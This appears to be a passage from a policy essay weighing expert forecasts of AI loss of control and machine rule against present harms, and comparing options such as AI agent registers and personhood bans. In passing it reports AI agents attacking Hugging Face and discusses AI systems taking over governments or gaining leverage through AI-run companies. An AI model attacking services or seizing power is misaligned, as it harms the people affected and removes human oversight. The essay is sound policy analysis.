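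|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This question misses much of what machine rule would involve, because AI systems could take over every government without killing anyone and the event wouldn't count. The panel's forecast about democracy is closer to the subject, though it could come true with humans still in power. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

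The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts wrote, gives no single probability for a loss of control. In February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

Individual estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01 per cent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

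### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way a weather forecaster can check a 70 per cent chance of rain, by counting how often it rained on 100 days with that forecast. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. That is a fair objection to percentage estimates of extinction risk, but researchers can test some of the steps behind them, such as whether AI agents stay within their limits.

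The 10 per cent figure also appears for very different events. It is AI Impacts' median for extinction or severe disempowerment at any time, and the institute's median for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave the same figure for a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if AI gets no further safeguards. That last event is far smaller than the first and should be much more likely, even with its shorter deadline. People may be using "10 per cent" to mean roughly "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

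The answers also depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 round the median was 10 per cent for the version about losing control and only 5 per cent for the general version, although the general risk includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two versions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they said 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation.

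In another study, people first read the odds of familiar rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5.

Worried people may also be more likely to answer surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the median attendee put the risk between 40 and 60 per cent. AI Impacts tries to avoid this bias by leaving risk out of its invitation. In 2023 it also found that researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This is good evidence against the bias, but it makes the figure less convincing,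 because a careful estimate should depend on whether someone has thought about the question.

People who train neural networks may also have no special insight into whether a tax office could still function without them. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can say how much of the 10 per cent concerns people surviving under machine rule. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main weaknesses.

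None of this means the estimates are too high. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's answer as 3.4 hours. METR listed a model at about that level in May, before the survey closed.

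The surveys show that some people who understand the technology are worried, but they don't establish whether legislators should plan for a 1 per cent chance or a 20 per cent chance.

### What the public thinks

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed US adults about the moral standing of AI since 2021. In 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI systems, meaning ones that can feel, would deserve respect, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. But 69 per cent wanted to ban sentient AI, and 63 per cent wanted to ban AI smarter than humans (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025).

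These answers are consistent, since someone can oppose creating a being and still want it treated decently once it exists. The 38 per cent is far above the 11 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll who would eventually allow rights or personhood. Much of the difference probably comes from the word "sentient", because respondents who read it have to assume something that philosophers dispute. Support for bans also depends on the question asked. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

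### The case for acting early

Lawmakers often have to act without knowing how likely a harm is. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which tells governments to regulate whenever something might cause serious harm. Taken literally, the principle forbids every option. For example, it rules out both approving a new drug and withholding it, because either could harm patients.

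Sunstein defends narrower versions of the precautionary principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that if a loss would be permanent, a society should be willing to pay something to keep its options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. If an outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators may sometimes use the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad.

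The argument for keeping options open applies well to machine rule, because control is easiest to keep before anyone depends on the systems. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of daily life and is hard to change. A ministry, for instance, can most easily insist on a manual backup before its staff forget how to work without the software.

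But Sunstein also warns that precautions bring irreversible losses of their own and can create new catastrophic risks. If governments restricted powerful AI to two or three licensed companies, for example, they would make an AI-enabled coup easier. If Salib and Goldstein are right, denying AI systems any rights could lead to the conflict it was meant to prevent.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

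Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think lawmakers should see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Adoption can move only as fast as organisations and laws can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it.

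On this view, people will have time to adapt, and a growing share of human work will consist of directing and checking AI. To make AI safe, Narayanan and Kapoor would supplement alignment with ordinary engineering and security tools, such as audits, monitoring, and software that has no more access than its job requires. They also want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit damage from any source and recover from it. They oppose drastic limits on who may have powerful AI, because such limits concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few suppliers. In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

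Someone who favours early action can answer that resilience depends on people still having the means to recover. A city recovers from a power cut because its engineers still control the grid. If AI systems controlled the grid, the budget and the police, people might have no way to recover. Slow adoption would give people more time to prevent this, but they would still have to act, because gradual disempowerment would happen through adoption.

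The two sides now agree on some points. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, but that much stronger systems would not be if they arrived soon. They also agreed that AI systems shouldn't yet make important decisions or control critical infrastructure, and that transparency and auditing would help. This agreement counts for more than either side's forecast because the two sides expect very different futures.

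### The case for dealing with present harm first

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk reject the debate over what robots are owed. They see robots as things people make and use, so asking whether to grant them rights is itself a mistake. They also consider the question a preoccupation of the privileged, while biased software harms people who have little power to object, companies collect private data, and badly paid workers label the examples that make machines look autonomous.

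The same criticism applies to talk of robot rulers. When a newspaper reports that an algorithm cut someone's benefits, readers may forget the minister who bought it. Robodebt's victims needed a correct calculation and a quick appeal, and a debate about machine consciousness would not have helped them get either.

Researchers' priorities partly support this objection. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 per cent were as concerned about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry.

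In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether one worry about AI crowds out another, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made people more worried about those threats but no less worried about bias or misinformation. However, the experiments measured public attention, and a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days. Several American states have used some of theirs on AI personhood, although no legislature was about to grant it.

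Supporters of early action can add that future people matter too, and that present harms can be the early stage of a later one. An office that can't correct a false debt won't be able to correct a more powerful system later. Birhane and van Dijk could accept this and still ask lawmakers to start with the people already in debt.

### A worked example

How much the choice between these positions matters depends on how much harm a measure does and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose, using invented figures, that machine rule would do 10,000 points of harm. A register of AI agents would do 1 point of harm, prevent a tenth of the risk and be easy to abolish. A permanent ban on advanced AI would do 300 points of harm, mostly through lost medicine and income, and prevent four-fifths of the risk.

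| | If the chance of machine rule is 0.2% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with no measure | 20 | 1,000 |
| Register: harm prevented minus cost | 2 − 1 = +1 | 100 − 1 = +99 |
| Permanent ban: harm prevented minus cost | 16 − 300 = −284 | 800 − 300 = +500 |

The register is worth having in both columns. It is justified at any probability above 0.1 per cent, while the ban is justified only above 3.75 per cent. Lawmakers can therefore adopt the register without deciding which experts are right, but the ban makes sense only if they side with the experts who give the higher probability.

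Being able to change course later is another reason to start small. Suppose lawmakers think the two probabilities are equally likely and expect to learn within ten years which is right. Banning the technology now is worth 108 points on average, while starting with the register and banning the technology only if the risk proves high is worth 250. A later ban could come too late, but with these figures waiting is still better unless the chance of that in the high-risk case is above about 71 per cent.

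That result assumes that people would learn something in the meantime, so measures that gather evidence have value beyond their direct effect. It also depends on how bad machine rule would be. If people stayed comfortable and the loss were only 1,000 points, the ban would be justified only if the probability were at least 37.5 per cent.

Strict maximin oddly ranks the ban below doing nothing. Neither measure makes machine rule impossible, so the ban only adds a loss of 300 points to the same worst outcome. Maximin is useful only when some policy removes the worst outcome altogether.

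### Sorting the real options

| Option | Cost if the risk is small | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a human answerable | Low, and victims benefit anyway | Easy |
| Register AI agents | Low to moderate | Easy |
| Delay personhood | Very low at present | Easy, if the delay has an end date |
| Ban personhood for good | Low now, possibly high later | Hard, if the ban is in a constitution |
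| Ban the technology | Very high | Lawmakers can lift the ban but can't recover the lost years |

Keeping a human answerable is the easiest measure to defend because it would be worth doing even if machine rule were impossible. Chesterman recommends making AI systems' code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight, and requiring financial security against possible harm. These rules would help a tenant with a burst pipe and keep somebody able to correct the system. The financial requirement could shut out small developers, so a legislature might start with systems that handle large sums or make decisions about the public.

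Registration is a little harder to justify, since dishonest operators wouldn't register and a register of every short-lived copy would be unmanageable. It makes most sense for agents that control money or public services. It would also show how quickly such agents were spreading, which nobody can currently track, and help lawmakers decide whether stronger measures were necessary.

Delaying personhood for AI systems does little harm now because the law hardly ever offers it. Brensing describes how authorities in Australia, Britain, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland rejected applications to name an AI system called DABUS as an inventor, on the ground that only a natural person can be an inventor. Delay would do more harm if AI systems became strong enough for Salib and Goldstein's bargain to matter. If the delay expired after, say, ten years unless the legislature renewed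 it, lawmakers would have to look at the evidence again.

A permanent ban on personhood adds little protection in the meantime, because AI systems without any rights could still come to direct a society. The best argument for a ban is that AI-run companies might gain political influence and press later legislatures to grant personhood just when refusing it mattered most. A constitutional ban would be harder for them to remove than an ordinary law, but it would be equally hard to remove if it turned out to be unjust. Requiring a two-thirds vote to grant personhood would offer some of the same protection while leaving the question open.

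A ban on the technology is the only option here that requires the probability to be fairly high or the last chance to act to be close. Narrower restrictions are available. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Officials can lift such an order once they know more, and it puts far less at stake than a ban on a whole field of research.

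### If AI systems did deserve protection

These comparisons count only harm to people. If some AI systems could suffer, delay would harm them too, perhaps in enormous numbers. A legislature that granted rights in 2040 could do nothing for systems that their owners had mistreated and deleted in the 2030s. Even if lawmakers postponed giving AI systems legal powers, people would still have the same obligations to any system that could feel.

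Lawmakers could reduce this danger without giving machines any power by banning gratuitous cruelty to them, as Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act would. If the systems felt nothing, such a law would restrict people for no one's benefit, though a narrow one would restrict them very little. Most of the Sentience Institute's respondents preferred to prevent the problem by not building sentient systems. That would work only if developers could tell which systems were sentient.

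Another inexpensive precaution is to store models instead of deleting them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released, for at least as long as the company exists. If people later decided that retiring one of these models had wronged it, they could run it again, though that would not undo any suffering that had already happened.
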